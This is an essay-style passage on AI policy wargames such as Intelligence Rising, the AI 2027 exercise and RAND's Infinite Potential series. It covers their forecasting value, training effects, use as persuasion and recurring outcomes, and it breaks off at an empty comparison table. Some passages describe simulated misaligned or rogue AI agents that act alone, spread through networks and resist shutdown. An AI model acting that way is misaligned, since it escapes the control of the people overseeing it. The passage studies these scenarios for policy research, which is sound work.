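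Rubel uses John Hanley's scale of what people may not know about a problem. Hanley also writes on wargaming. At the easy end of the scale, people know everything that matters and can calculate the answer. Further along, they know the odds, either of the starting conditions or of what an action will lead to, as with a roll of dice. Under "strategic indeterminacy", they know the starting conditions, but the result depends on the choices of competing players. Under "structural indeterminacy", they understand important parts of the problem too poorly to describe it in any of these ways.

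The nurses' dispute mostly involved strategic indeterminacy, which the experiments show role-play handles well. The AI race also involves much structural indeterminacy, since nobody knows how fast AI will improve or whether a very capable system will be safe. Hanley considers wargaming suitable for such poorly structured problems, but Rubel adds that the knowledge it yields is then poorly structured too, which makes the results harder to trust.

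Some parts of a game are less artificial than others. Rubel notes that when teams in a wargame pass orders through a command system, the communication actually takes place, so researchers can study it as real behaviour even though the battle is simulated. Something similar may be true of AI games. When two teams negotiate a treaty and quarrel over inspections, their mistrust is real, even if the players are not the people who would negotiate an actual treaty. The pace of research in the game, by contrast, comes from a chart or a forecast.

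Players also tend to be more aggressive than they would be in real life. According to Rubel, this is because no lives are at stake, no subordinates object, and players don't have to plan for what happens after the last move. Someone playing an AI company's chief executive, for example, can gamble on an unsafe system in the final turn without facing the consequences. Rubel also warns that umpires who decide outcomes freely may steer the game towards what the sponsor or the schedule needs. He thinks such games can help people find relationships and flaws in plans, but cannot show "who would win". The warning applies to Intelligence Rising and the AI 2027 exercise as well.

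One of his cases shows both the value and the limits of an indication. Before the battle of Midway in 1942, the Japanese fleet's staff played through the operation, and someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese carriers while they were raiding the island. The planners seem to have ignored the question, since their plan depended on surprise, and American carriers then carried out such an ambush. The game had brought up the right possibility, but it gave the staff no measure of how likely the ambush was, and the question is easy to remember because the ambush happened.

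### A test on live decisions

Applying Green's method to AI decisions that nobody has made yet would settle the question. The existing AI games can't easily be used for this, because most of them open with events that may never happen, such as an uncontrolled AI taking over factories.

Researchers could choose real decisions due within a few months, such as whether a laboratory will postpone a release after a failed safety test, or whether two governments will sign a draft agreement. They would describe each one and fix the list of possible outcomes in advance. An open game beforehand could help draw up that list, which would put Schelling's point to use. About ten groups would then role-play each decision, while experts and forecasters made predictions from the same material without playing. The researchers would publish all the forecasts before the decision, which would remove the hindsight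 problem, and score them afterwards.

Twenty decisions would probably be enough for a first answer. A method that is right 60% of the time would have about an 87% chance of getting at least ten right, compared with about 5% for a method that is right 30% of the time. Green estimated that ten role-plays of one conflict, including a week to write the description, took about 50 hours of an expert's time, so twenty decisions would take about 1,000 hours. Success would support using short role-plays to forecast a rival's next move, but it would not support a ten-year storyline, in which each decision depends on earlier ones and on technology that nobody has built.

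## The view that the value lies in what players learn

According to CSER, the developers of Intelligence Rising wanted decision-makers to stress-test their assumptions and get a stronger sense of what gradual AI progress might mean. Neither aim requires the story in the game to come true. Airline pilots practise engine failures in a simulator, and the practice is useful even though most of them will never have a real one. If AI games work the same way, they only need to make players better at handling whatever does happen, and it matters much less that nobody has shown the games can forecast a race to RTAI.

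### Why playing might teach more than reading

In *Why Wargaming Works* (2011), Peter Perla and ED McGrady, analysts at the Center for Naval Analyses, think players gain a "synthetic experience" that resembles real life more than reading does. In their account, a reader of fiction briefly believes everything on the page, and then a slower process separates the invented parts from the real ones. That process works harder if the reader might have to act on the information. Readers of a novel never have to act on it, but players have to act on invented facts throughout the game, so they have a reason to treat those facts as true until it ends.

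The psychological evidence Perla and McGrady offer is slight. In one experiment, students who had read a suspenseful account of George Washington's election took longer to confirm that he was the first president than students who had read a plain one. Perla and McGrady concede that this "doesn't prove much". The experiment measured a brief hesitation after reading a passage, not a lasting change after a game.

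Perla and McGrady's argument about responsibility is stronger. Someone can read a report on a crisis and agree with all of it without facing any consequences, but a player whose order goes wrong has to watch it happen, explain it to the others at the table and decide what to do next. They think this experience gives players some idea of the strain on real decision-makers, and that it helps even when the real crisis looks nothing like the game. They also think it counteracts planners' tendency to dismiss unlikely disasters because preparing for them doesn't seem worthwhile.

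Speed is probably the aspect of AI progress that reading conveys worst. An official can read a forecast of very fast progress, accept it, and still assume there will be time for a consultation. In the AI 2027 exercise, AI improves every half hour unless the players agree to pause. Someone playing that official might spend two turns drafting a licensing rule, then find it covers systems nobody uses any more. The player also faces opponents who want the plan to fail, and learns in the debrief what they did in secret. Perla and McGrady take a similar idea from the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner, who thought people could learn to handle complex problems by going through one situation after another and discussing their mistakes.

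The historical record is mixed. Perla and McGrady credit the US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s with helping to train the commanders who won the war in the Pacific, but they note that a game the Federal Emergency Management Agency played in July 2004 did not seem to help it respond to Hurricane Katrina the following year. Neither case shows how much the games contributed, since the commanders also had long careers at sea and the agency might have done even worse without its game.

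### What players of AI games report

In one online game of Intelligence Rising, which the players wrote up afterwards, most of these things happened within a few turns. The players came from a training programme for AI safety research. Two of them played the US government and spent six years of game time building a treaty under which the big companies would stop advancing AI and work on safety. Meanwhile the person playing China, who had played before, secretly built up cyber power until he was close to winning. The US team responded by letting Alphabet break the treaty, on the understanding that it would research only cyber weapons. Alphabet openly pursued human-level AI instead. The US team had about two minutes to react and had already used both its actions. China then attacked Alphabet's headquarters.

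One of the US players wrote that it disturbed him how readily he had traded cooperation for a slim chance of winning. He had understood before that a few panicked minutes could lead to catastrophe, but he had never felt it. This is the sort of change Perla and McGrady would expect.

Some of the other lessons from that game are practical. When the person playing China copied out the final draft of the treaty, he left out a line banning hacking, and the US player signed it in a hurry without noticing. Anyone who has done that once will probably read the next draft more carefully. But the person playing Alphabet thought his biggest mistake was doing the research in the open. He had done so partly because he didn't understand how secret actions worked, so his lesson was about how to play Intelligence Rising. The US player complained that under the rules either one team won or everyone lost, with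 no shared victory, so some of what he learned about why people race may come from the scoring.

The players at the Warsaw exercise on AGI and animal welfare were movement leaders who knew their own field well but mostly did not work on AI. Sentient Futures ran the exercise, giving them roles that matched their expertise and having them play four rounds in three hours. At one point in the game, animal rights advocates organised a strike by vegan employees of a major AI company over the use of its technology in farming. The strike worked briefly, until American laboratories developed AGI. The strikers then became replaceable, and the government ordered the company to fire them.

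Afterwards, one participant thought the animal groups had come badly prepared and that nobody had done proper strategy work beforehand. Another said that the usual campaigning methods had no time to work, and had concluded that the movement would soon lose its chance to influence the future for animals. These participants set strategy for their organisations, so a change of mind could affect what those organisations do. However, Sentient Futures selected and paraphrased the comments, and has not reported whether any participant's organisation later acted differently.

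Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who played the AI in the five-hour AI 2027 exercise, already worked on AI risk. Fortune's *Former OpenAI researcher thinks its time to war game AI superintelligence scenarios* (2025) describes Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, as his friend and former teammate. In "A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk", published in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, Adler says the role showed him what it is like to try to succeed as a misaligned AI. The Fortune article draws on the same account, so the two count as one testimony. Since a dice roll had set the character's values, Adler could learn from playing it how such a system might get its way, but not whether anyone will build one.

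All these players chose to take part, and most of those quoted had something interesting to say, which is usually why people write such accounts. Responses to a survey after a demonstration game in Amsterdam were less enthusiastic. Organisers at HvA, the city's university of applied sciences, were testing a megagame about AI and ethics. They asked players whether it had made them more aware of environmental risks and other people's perspectives, and whether they better understood how complex the ethical issues are. About half the answers were positive and most of the rest neutral. Several players said they had not known what their goals were, and the organisers concluded that the demonstration was not enough to teach everything they wanted.

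They then ran a full three-hour version with thirty students and staff. HvA's *Age of Intelligence* (2024) quotes no survey results from it, but players often used the word "chaos" in interviews, and the organisers regard that chaos as part of the game's value. One interviewee suggested that people easily compromise their morals when they have material goals.

### The facilitators' impressions

Few people have watched as many players as the three senior facilitators of Intelligence Rising. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had an elicitation expert, who is trained to draw out people's judgements systematically, question all three. The facilitators thought that players had changed some of their beliefs, become humbler and gained empathy. They caution that these are only impressions, because they saw most players for a single afternoon, in a game they had helped to design, and could not compare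 them with similar people who had not played.

A separate study was supposed to fill this gap. The journal version of the paper by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, published in February 2025, describes an evaluation of the participants as forthcoming, with Mani as lead author, but the evaluation does not seem to have appeared. For now, the only measurements come from games on other subjects.

### Measurements from other games

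The closest comparison is probably World Climate, a role-play in which participants act as delegates to United Nations climate talks. They negotiate pledges, which a facilitator enters into a computer model that estimates the resulting warming. Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 participants before and after play, in 39 sessions in eight countries, for *Combining Role-Play with Interactive Simulation to Motivate Informed Climate Action* (2018). Afterwards participants knew more about climate change, felt more urgency and more hope, and were more eager to learn and act. American participants who oppose government regulation of markets gained as much as the others.

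Participants whose sense of urgency rose also tended to become more willing to act, but gains in knowledge were not linked to willingness. This fits Perla and McGrady's idea that games work through feeling. It should worry anyone who hopes games will lead to better-informed decisions, because people seem to have left motivated whether or not they had learned much.

The study had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of the game from the effect of spending an afternoon on climate change with a good teacher. World Climate also has an advantage over every AI game, because its feedback comes from a model that scientists have checked against climate data and larger models. In Intelligence Rising, players get feedback from a facilitator and dice rolls.

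Studies with comparison groups find smaller benefits. *A Meta-Analysis of the Cognitive and Motivational Effects of Serious Games* (Wouters, van Nimwegen and colleagues, 2013) combined 77 comparisons between computer games made for teaching and conventional instruction. Players scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on learning, which means that the average player did better than about 61% of the people taught conventionally. On later tests of retention, the difference was 0.36. Players learned more when they worked in groups, had several sessions and got other teaching alongside the game. AI games are played in groups, but most people play only once.

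*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Instructional Effectiveness of Computer-Based Simulation Games* (Sitzmann, 2011) pooled 65 samples of trainees. Those who used simulation games had 11% higher factual knowledge than comparison groups, remembered 9% more later, and were 20% more confident in their own ability. But when the comparison group was also taught actively, it learned more than the group using games. This is probably the most awkward finding for AI games, since the obvious alternative to a four-hour role-play is a four-hour seminar in which people argue.

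The evidence for the debrief is better. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples with 2,136 people and found an average d of 0.67, which means the average person who had a debrief did better than about 75% of those who had none. The benefit was similar in simulated and real settings. But the studies measured performance on tasks that researchers could score. A debrief works well when the group can tell what went wrong, and after a game about a race to RTAI, nobody knows whether signing the treaty was a mistake.

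### Learning something false

Perla and McGrady themselves warn that a game can teach false beliefs as effectively as true ones. Their main example is Dark Winter, a two-day exercise on a smallpox attack held in June 2001, with former senator Sam Nunn as the US president. The designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others, which Perla and McGrady consider far too high and which made the outbreak almost unstoppable. Nunn later told Congress about "simulated shock, stress, and horror" and said the game had convinced him that the country was unprepared. His distress depended partly on a number the designers had picked, and other exercises then applied some of the same assumptions to other diseases.

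The comparison with flight simulators breaks down at the same point. A simulator has to show correctly how an aircraft handles after an engine fails, or pilots will learn the wrong reactions, but it does not have to predict when that will happen. Someone who defends AI games as training need not claim that their events will happen, but the games still have to get the responses roughly right, such as whether a rival would honour a pause or how long a government would take to seize a company.

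Some lessons depend less than others on whether the game's scenario is accurate. A player who finds out that they sign documents without reading them, or that their organisation has no plan, has learned something about themselves or their colleagues that would hold even if AI progressed slowly. The Warsaw participant's conclusion that time is running out depends more on the scenario. Sentient Futures adapted its game from the AI 2027 exercise and wrote the starting scenario itself, calling the forecast amateurish, so the organisers chose the speed that left campaigns no time to work. They present the outcomes as a starting point for discussion and say they are not a prediction.

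A game can also mislead players by leaving things out. Perla and McGrady describe a "sanitary fantasy" in which nothing embarrassing happens and nobody on the players' own side misbehaves. They doubt that a game about the Iraq war could have been realistic without something like the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, which few designers would have imagined. An AI game in which no laboratory ever hides a failed safety test has the same weakness.

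Designers can reduce the danger. Perla and McGrady suggest that Dark Winter could have put as much stress on its players with a smaller outbreak among especially vulnerable people. An AI game could likewise keep the hard decision but have the technology advance more slowly. The other remedy is to correct players' impressions in the debrief, but nobody has measured whether a few minutes of explanation undo the effect of four hours of play.

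Players' own reports can't establish how much they learned. *Self-Assessment of Knowledge* (Sitzmann, Ely and colleagues, 2010) found that people's ratings of their learning were only moderately related to what they had actually learned, and more closely related to their motivation and satisfaction. An exciting game should therefore get good ratings just after play even if it taught little. Players' feelings may also fade within weeks, and they can easily say on the day that they intend to act without later doing so.

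### A trial that would answer the objections

Researchers could randomly assign officials and company staff who have signed up for an AI game to play it, attend a seminar of the same length on the same material, or wait. The seminar group matters most, given Sitzmann's finding about active instruction. Everyone would take a test on the day and another six months later.

At six months they would also take part in a short crisis exercise on an unfamiliar subject, such as a power failure during a trade dispute. Judges who did not know each participant's group would score their decisions, for example on whether they asked what a rival might be hiding. The researchers could then check whether participants had done anything at work that they had not planned before, such as writing a response plan.

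Researchers could test for false lessons by giving half the players a version of the game in which AI advances quickly and the other half a version in which it advances slowly. If the first half later forecast faster real-world progress than the second, they would have learned the designers' assumption.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of 0.29, the trial would need about 190 people in each group, and more once we account for people at the same table influencing one another. If a tenth of the variation in scores came from which table a person sat at, each group would need about 350 people, or 35 games of ten. The Intelligence Rising team took almost four years to run 43 games, so several organisations would have to share the work. Researchers at RAi UK, a British programme on responsible AI, have tried something similar on a small scale. They adapted a megagame for collecting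 data and ran it with the same scenarios in Britain and Australia, although it deals with issues such as misinformation and fairness instead of a race between laboratories.

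## The view that these games are a form of persuasion

Those who regard AI games as persuasion think the games mostly change players' minds without giving them evidence. For example, players who spend an afternoon in a scenario where AI advances quickly may go home expecting fast progress. This view doesn't assume that designers act in bad faith. A designer who believes that racing to develop AI is dangerous will build that danger into the game, and players will then think they discovered it for themselves.

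### Tom Nook's loans

Ian Bogost, a game designer and scholar, introduced the term "procedural rhetoric" for this kind of influence. In 2007 he defined it as "the art of persuasion through rule-based representations and interactions", as opposed to speech, writing or pictures. *Labour and Love* (2023), an essay on the video game *Spiritfarer*, quotes this definition.

*The Rhetoric of Video Games* (Bogost, 2008) uses *Animal Crossing*, a Nintendo game about life in a village of talking animals, as one example. The player arrives with no money, and a raccoon shopkeeper called Tom Nook provides a small house on credit. The player earns money by fishing and hunting for fossils, spends it on furniture, and soon runs out of room. Whenever the player visits his shop, Nook offers an extension, and each extension comes with a larger loan. The bigger house has space for more furniture. Meanwhile,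 the player's repayments turn Nook's wooden shack into a two-storey department store.

Bogost's five-year-old son worked out the problem with debt by trying to get a house as big as his father's in the game, where nobody in the village lectures the player about it. Bogost reads the game as a criticism of consumer debt and adds that designers can make such claims without meaning to.

The designers also left out things such as compound interest. A player could therefore conclude that a mortgage is a harmless way to get a nicer house, so the same rules may support more than one argument.

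### How a dice roll makes the case against racing

The last turn of Intelligence Rising works as an argument of this kind. Each team with RTAI rolls for safety, and one failure ruins everyone. Suppose a careful company has an 80% chance of a safe system, while a rival that put nearly all its researchers into building RTAI first has a 50% chance. The chance of a good outcome is 80% if only the careful company builds RTAI, but 40% if both do.

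The careful company could move more people to safety research and reach 90%, but the joint chance would rise only to 45%. Getting the rival to 80% instead would raise it to 64%. A player who works this out will start looking for a treaty or a way to sabotage the rival. Players can come to believe that racing is dangerous, or that companies cannot make themselves safe on their own, without anyone at the table saying so.

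This lesson depends on rolling separately for each team that builds RTAI. Whether anyone can make such a system safe may be mostly a fact about the technology, the same for every laboratory, and a designer who thought so would roll once for the whole world. If the chance of safety is 70%, a single roll gives a good ending 70% of the time, whether one team or four build RTAI. With separate rolls, four teams get a good ending only 24% of the time. Both methods are defensible ways to represent something nobody knows.

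A designer could also confine the damage to the team that built the unsafe system, as when a manufacturer has to recall a product. This rule is hard to defend for a technology as powerful as RTAI, but a designer who expected AI to be an ordinary technology might choose it. Players would then treat safety as each company's own business.

Some of the rules discourage a team from stopping alone, because a team can also win through sheer power and one that stops while others carry on may lose. Together, the rules favour restraint that everyone agrees to and someone can verify, which is a policy position that some participants may reject.

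### What the makers say they want

Gruetzemacher and colleagues give Intelligence Rising two purposes, one of which is to raise awareness of catastrophic and existential risks (existential risks threaten humanity's survival or long-term future). They also acknowledge that the designers made AI progress fast partly to change players' minds. Raising awareness was less prominent in the 2020 paper by Avin and colleagues, which named training AI developers and policy professionals as a primary purpose, alongside exploring futures. That paper included raising awareness in a longer list of things role-play might do, next to promoting "shared visions for beneficial AI".

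The slides that introduce the game, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, instead promise players that it will expose them to dynamics and decisions "representative of the future of AI tech development". A player who takes this claim of accuracy literally has little reason to ask which dynamics the designers selected. A researcher who reads the paper knows more about the game's aims than an official who has only seen the slides.

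RAND says its games should help governments and other institutions prepare for AGI, and does not present them as advocacy. But every Infinite Potential game assumes that AI advances faster than governance can keep up. Players who recommend more preparation are therefore partly repeating the premise, though their advice on what to prepare depends less on it.

### Who pays for the games

The Long Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce existential risk, and Ramana Kumar, an AI safety researcher, have funded Intelligence Rising. Gruetzemacher and colleagues disclose this funding and the payments to facilitators. In 2024 the game's assets passed to the charity Technology Strategy Roleplay. Paid facilitators have a reason to think well of the game, and this matters especially because much of the published evidence is their recollections.

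The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit that depends on donations and grants. Its main interest in the outcome is probably its reputation. It published the forecast its exercise is based on, so players who come to find it believable will also think better of the forecasters.

RAND funded its report on 26 games, played between June 2025 and February 2026, from its own operating income and gifts. It names seven donors, including Good Ventures, Founders Pledge, Longview and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). RAND says that it initiated the project independently and that donors have no influence over findings or recommendations.

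There is no particular reason to doubt that assurance, but it covers only what researchers conclude, and donors can influence a field just by choosing which projects to support. Someone who worries about losing control of AI is more likely to pay for a game about that than for one in which the technology disappoints and investors lose their money. If most funders share this worry, the games will reflect it, even if no funder asks for a rule change.

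### Games that campaign openly

Some games are openly meant to persuade. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, launched a contest with more than $100,000 in prizes for creative work based on an essay by Anthony Aguirre, one of its leaders. The contest page, *Keep The Future Human*, suggests entries such as a comic book, a section of a political party's platform, and a "tycoon-style video game" about how society handles superintelligence. Aguirre and his colleagues judged entries partly on whether they would "motivate action in the real world". The institute also encouraged entrants to plan how they would reach an audience and offered grants of $500 to help.

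*The Choice Before Us*, a browser game, was one response to the contest. Its maker, Nick, describes it in *A browser game about AI safety*. The player runs a small AI laboratory and soon acquires a rival. If the player moves too slowly, the rival can steal their resources, and if the player moves too fast without alignment, everyone loses. Late in the game, the player can support or oppose a safety framework. The player wins by building "Tool AI", limited systems that help people without replacing them, which is close to what the essay recommends. As the player's AI becomes more powerful, the interface starts to malfunction by design.

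The rule for the safety framework rests on a large assumption about enforcement. If the framework passes, the rival will probably cheat, get caught and have to shut down. Some opponents of AI regulation think the opposite would happen, with honest companies complying while cheats went undetected, and they can't test that in the game. But Nick says plainly that the game is not a simulation and that he made compromises for fun. He hopes players will share it with friends and family who know little about alignment, because "sometimes a game gets through where an essay wouldn't". He also urges readers to read the essay.

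CivAI, which builds demonstrations of AI, is equally open about what it wants players to conclude from *We Need to Talk*, a game in which they talk aloud with AI characters and try to convince them to make the right decision. The first conclusion it lists is that AI is "already freakishly advanced". This lesson depends less on invented rules than most do, because players are speaking to a real AI system and can judge how good it is. The accompanying claim that AI will change the world is a forecast, which players can't test by talking to a character.

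Smaller projects make similar choices. In the browser-based *AI Governance Strategy Game*, great powers and laboratories are already racing to AGI, and the player, the "hero of this story", must make sure humanity survives. The player can choose the difficulty. The game's maker explains in *Playing At Saving the World* that he was trying to classify proposals for governing AI and could not find a clear scheme, so the game is partly a catalogue of policies other people have proposed.

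The Inclusive AI Project plans an interactive film in which the chief executive of an American AI company must choose between racing and slowing down. The film will draw on a forthcoming sequel to *AI 2027*, with the AI Futures Project's permission. Those two options leave out the possibility that the company cannot build superintelligence at any speed.

### The case against persuading people this way

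A game designer can build in the assumption that more laboratories mean more danger by having each team roll its own dice. An essay making that argument would have to state the assumption, and a reader could disagree with it. Players treat it as a fact about their world for four hours, then reach the conclusion apparently without help. Because the conclusion feels like their own discovery, they may hold it more firmly than anything they read and never notice the assumption behind it.

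The games scholar Miguel Sicart makes a related complaint about political video games. In *Against Procedurality* (2011), he argues that many of them offer players only a few actions and lead them through steps the designer has already thought out. He writes that "the designer, in this case, plays the player." His criticism applies more to *The Choice Before Us* than to Intelligence Rising, where players can at least propose their own moves.

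People who dispute the idea of an "AI race" object more specifically to talk of a race. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers whom Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite, warned in 2018 that such talk could make governments feel insecure, discourage cooperation, and push developers to cut corners on safety, even if nobody was racing. By this argument, a game that warns of a race might help to create one.

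Intelligence Rising lets players negotiate and even pause, but one way to win is to build radically transformative AI first and safely. Someone who thinks Beijing mainly wants AI for its factories and public services can play China that way, but will probably lose and look naive. An American official who plays against a Chinese team with strong reasons to race may go back to work thinking of China that way. The debrief may cover the pace of AI progress without anyone mentioning that the victory conditions gave the Chinese team its reasons to race.

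The conclusions also reach people who never played. Axios reported that in Intelligence Rising, states that think they are falling behind sometimes attack the leader to stop it from deploying RTAI. It also reported that the developers say this concern has been growing. Axios readers had no debrief in which to ask how the game rewards such an attack.

Nobody has shown that an AI game made any government more inclined to race to develop AI, and players may just as easily leave more interested in treaties. But the designers want senior decision-makers to play, so a few misled players could matter.

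### Replies from designers and from Sicart

Defenders can point out that every game selects what to show. Bogost thinks *Animal Crossing* simplifies the world to draw attention to certain parts of it, and essays, forecasts and computer models do the same. This is a fair answer to the objection that a game leaves things out, but a weaker one if the omissions all favour one conclusion, for example if AI always advances quickly, rivals always want to win and no laboratory ever gives up.

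Intelligence Rising's designers admit their facilitators' biases in print, and they use the debrief to disclose assumptions and collect disagreements. Few campaign groups invite their audience to write down objections. But the debrief protects only the people who stay for it, and someone who gets a link to a browser game from a friend has no facilitator to argue with.

Players can also defy the rules, or at least the designers' expectations. They can merge two rival companies or refuse to build RTAI, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players do push back. The AI 2027 exercise gives them even more freedom, since it has no list of permitted moves. Players have much less control over the background assumptions. The Tencent team, for example, cannot decide that alignment has turned out to be easy, because a dice roll determines that.

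Sicart goes deeper by rejecting the idea that a game's meaning lies in its rules. He thinks it comes from what players do with the rules, since they bring their own values, reinterpret rules and ignore some of them. He also complains that the theory of procedural rhetoric has little data behind it, and notes that designers who trust their rules to convey a message tend to publish explanations anyway. Rod Humble, for example, made a game that represents marriage entirely through abstract rules, and then had to explain on its website what the rules meant.

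The online game of Intelligence Rising in which the treaty collapsed partly supports his view, since its players drew quite different lessons from it.

Sicart probably overstates his case against Bogost, who thinks players can "understand, evaluate, and deliberate" the claims a game makes. *In Defense of Procedurality*, an essay on the website First Person Scholar, also rejects the charge that Bogost's theory ignores players. The World Climate role-play moved its participants in the same direction on average, a pattern that would be weaker if meaning came entirely from the players.

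Sicart considers single-player puzzle games more predictable than games in which several people bring their own intentions. His argument is therefore more reassuring about a game played by ten people around a table than about a browser game played alone.

### Persuasion that players can answer

Persuasion is not a fault in itself. *Introduction to the Issue* discusses one of Bogost's examples, the *McDonald's Video Game*, in which the player slaughters cattle and serves tainted meat to make a profit. Its makers, Molleindustria, obviously want to attack the fast-food industry, so players can take that into account.

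It matters more whether players know that someone is trying to convince them, and whether they can dispute the assumptions in front of the others. CivAI states its purpose but seems to give players little chance to argue about it. Intelligence Rising offers that chance in the debrief, though its slides are less frank than its papers. The worst case would be a session presented as neutral training that relies on a hidden forecast and has no debrief. A good game can come close to this by accident if it runs late and the organisers drop the debrief at the end.

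A player, or an official deciding whether to attend, can check four things:

- Which rule produced the most striking outcome, and would a different but reasonable rule have reversed it? *Proceduralist Readings*, a paper on interpreting games, recommends tracing each part of a game's supposed meaning to its exact source. For the final catastrophe in Intelligence Rising, that source may be the separate dice rolls.
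- Could someone with the opposite view have turned out to be right within the game? The *Singularity Possibilities Map*, a web project, makes a useful contrast. It asks about 20 questions and works out the future that the player's own answers imply, and several of its 28 outcomes are plateaus in which AI stops improving much.
- Who paid, what do the makers want, and did players hear this before they started or only find it later in a paper?
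- What happens to objections? Organisers who record them and publish the common ones are treating players as critics. Organisers who only ask players to share the game or sign up to a cause are running a campaign, and its conclusions need support from somewhere other than the game.

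## What the AI games found and how it compares with later events

Real events could provide some of that outside support. The published findings from Intelligence Rising are based on 43 games, the last of which took place in July 2024, and RAND began publishing results from its own games in October 2025. Companies and governments have since faced a few of the situations that players faced.

### What kept happening in Intelligence Rising

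Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe 25 recurring trends, grouped into 12 clusters. The three facilitators compiled them from notes and memory, so most of the frequencies are phrases such as "usually" or "in quite a few games".

Theft of AI research was one of the most common events. Governments did most of it, mainly by hacking, though some also bribed people inside rival laboratories. Late in the game, one bloc often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power, and the bloc with more cyber power could then steal the other's research. Pooling defences did not always prevent theft, because the outcome still depended on dice rolls. If the theft came in the last turn, a team that had led throughout could lose its advantage with no time to respond.

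The blocs usually followed national lines. People playing the Chinese government and Tencent or Baidu would sit at one table and plan their moves together, although the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams and not told them to cooperate. American companies tended to side with their own government too, but they often wanted light regulation in return, and they went behind its back much more often than Chinese companies did. Towards the end, the Chinese government often nationalised its company, while the US government more often settled for a partnership, and the American company often kept the final say over deploying RTAI.

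Companies that did their research in public almost always ended up racing one another. They poached staff and assigned most of their researchers to new capabilities, leaving safety until RTAI was close. Then they rushed to finish the safety research or tried to get governments to pay for it. Several teams often reached RTAI in the same final turn.

Government teams mostly dealt with harms that had already appeared. Some of their players were still working on misinformation and data governance while companies were automating jobs on a large scale or getting close to RTAI. The designers had built in the companies' head start, but the players chose their own priorities. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' example, global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. After strong safety measures in the first turns, players sometimes moved on to other goals.

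Elections made American policy less steady. US teams sometimes spent the whole turn before an election helping the president's party win. When a Republican replaced a Democrat, the new administration tended to abandon agreements that other countries had relied on. Players portrayed China as more predictable than the United States and at least as careful about safety. But in about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan, mainly for its chip factories. The invasions set American companies back a good deal but did not stop AI progress.

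### Treaties, attacks and the last decision

Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down work on RTAI or build it jointly. In those games, at least one team with a lot of research capacity usually cheated. Governments that left negotiation until the final turns rarely found terms that suited both sides, and their hurried agreements often ended in cyber or military conflict in the closing minutes.

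In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from getting RTAI. Some conflicts late in the game involved troops, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons. The facilitators think fear explains the attacks on the leader, because a government may see a rival's RTAI as a threat to its existence unless a treaty protects other states' independence afterwards. They now think a good ending often requires such a guarantee. They also say they have become more willing to accept China getting RTAI first if Western states keep their autonomy, since they think that would be far better than a catastrophe.

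In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly gave the team about to deploy RTAI the option of waiting, but no team ever chose to delay over an imminent safety concern. Many of these players had a background in AI safety, and in almost every game at least one team had championed safety.

Players sometimes paused development before anyone had AGI or comprehensive AI services, so that they could check the safety of the systems they had. Those games frequently ended better, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that such caution is perhaps less realistic. Once a team had RTAI ready to deploy, however, safety worries never stopped the team from deploying it.

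### What RAND's players asked for

RAND's games have no rival teams, so their findings are mostly about what officials would need in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of the rogue-AI cyberattack game over two months from spring 2025. In every run, players argued about who had launched the attack because their plans depended on the answer.

If China was behind the attack, players considered it an act of war and wanted to respond forcefully and deter or forestall a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If the culprit was an AI that nobody controlled, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks before it spread. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for that help, so acting on a wrong guess about the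 culprit could undermine the right response.

Players therefore wanted the government to be able to trace an AI agent to its owner quickly and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of power and water systems and isolating data centres that might be infected.

When players learned in the second turn that the agents were acting alone, they wanted to know what the agents were after and how to communicate with them. In all four runs they tried to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do it. Private companies build and run most of these systems, and some of the robots might be imports. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then, though RAND's script had already fixed how far the agents would spread.

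*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the game about Chinese and American projects to reach AGI. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or hinder China's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. This split probably reflects what the players believed before they arrived, because they could not win anything in RAND's game, whereas Intelligence Rising rewards a team for getting RTAI first. Players also had to judge whether the company's claim to have reached AGI was true, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly.

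Between June 2025 and April 2026, seven games in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series covered "societal warfare". In this scenario, China runs an influence campaign that exploits American anger about AI taking jobs, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. Attribution was again a problem because players struggled to tell protest from foreign influence, and they did not reach decisions in time to be useful. They also thought state and local officials might face the campaign first, without clear communication with Washington. RAND adds that the hostile messages were not very convincing in themselves, but worked because their audience already distrusted the government and AI companies.

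The 26 economic games in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series ran from April 2025 to May 2026. In nearly all of them, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining or unemployment insurance could help them. Income tax revenue would fall just as demand for public spending rose. Players also feared that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist oversight, and they found no way to keep pace with China that did not risk more instability at home.

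RAND's other report on 26 games covers June 2025 to February 2026 and five scenarios. One scenario, Remote Control, belongs to a set that deals partly with the loss of technical control over AI. Another, Business and Civil Society, also appears in the economic report, which covers a period that includes all of those months. RAND does not say in either summary whether it counted any games in both reports. The other four scenarios need at least one game each, so at most 22 games can be in both, and the two reports together cover between 30 and 52 separate games. A point that appears in both reports may therefore not be two independent findings.

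*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers. International negotiations moved too slowly for the simulated crisis, and governments had to rely on whatever the AI developer chose to tell them.

### Findings against events in 2025 and 2026

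The table compares the main findings with events up to early October 2026. A finding is marked "cannot be judged" if the situation it describes has not yet occurred.

| Finding | Comparison with events |
|---|---|
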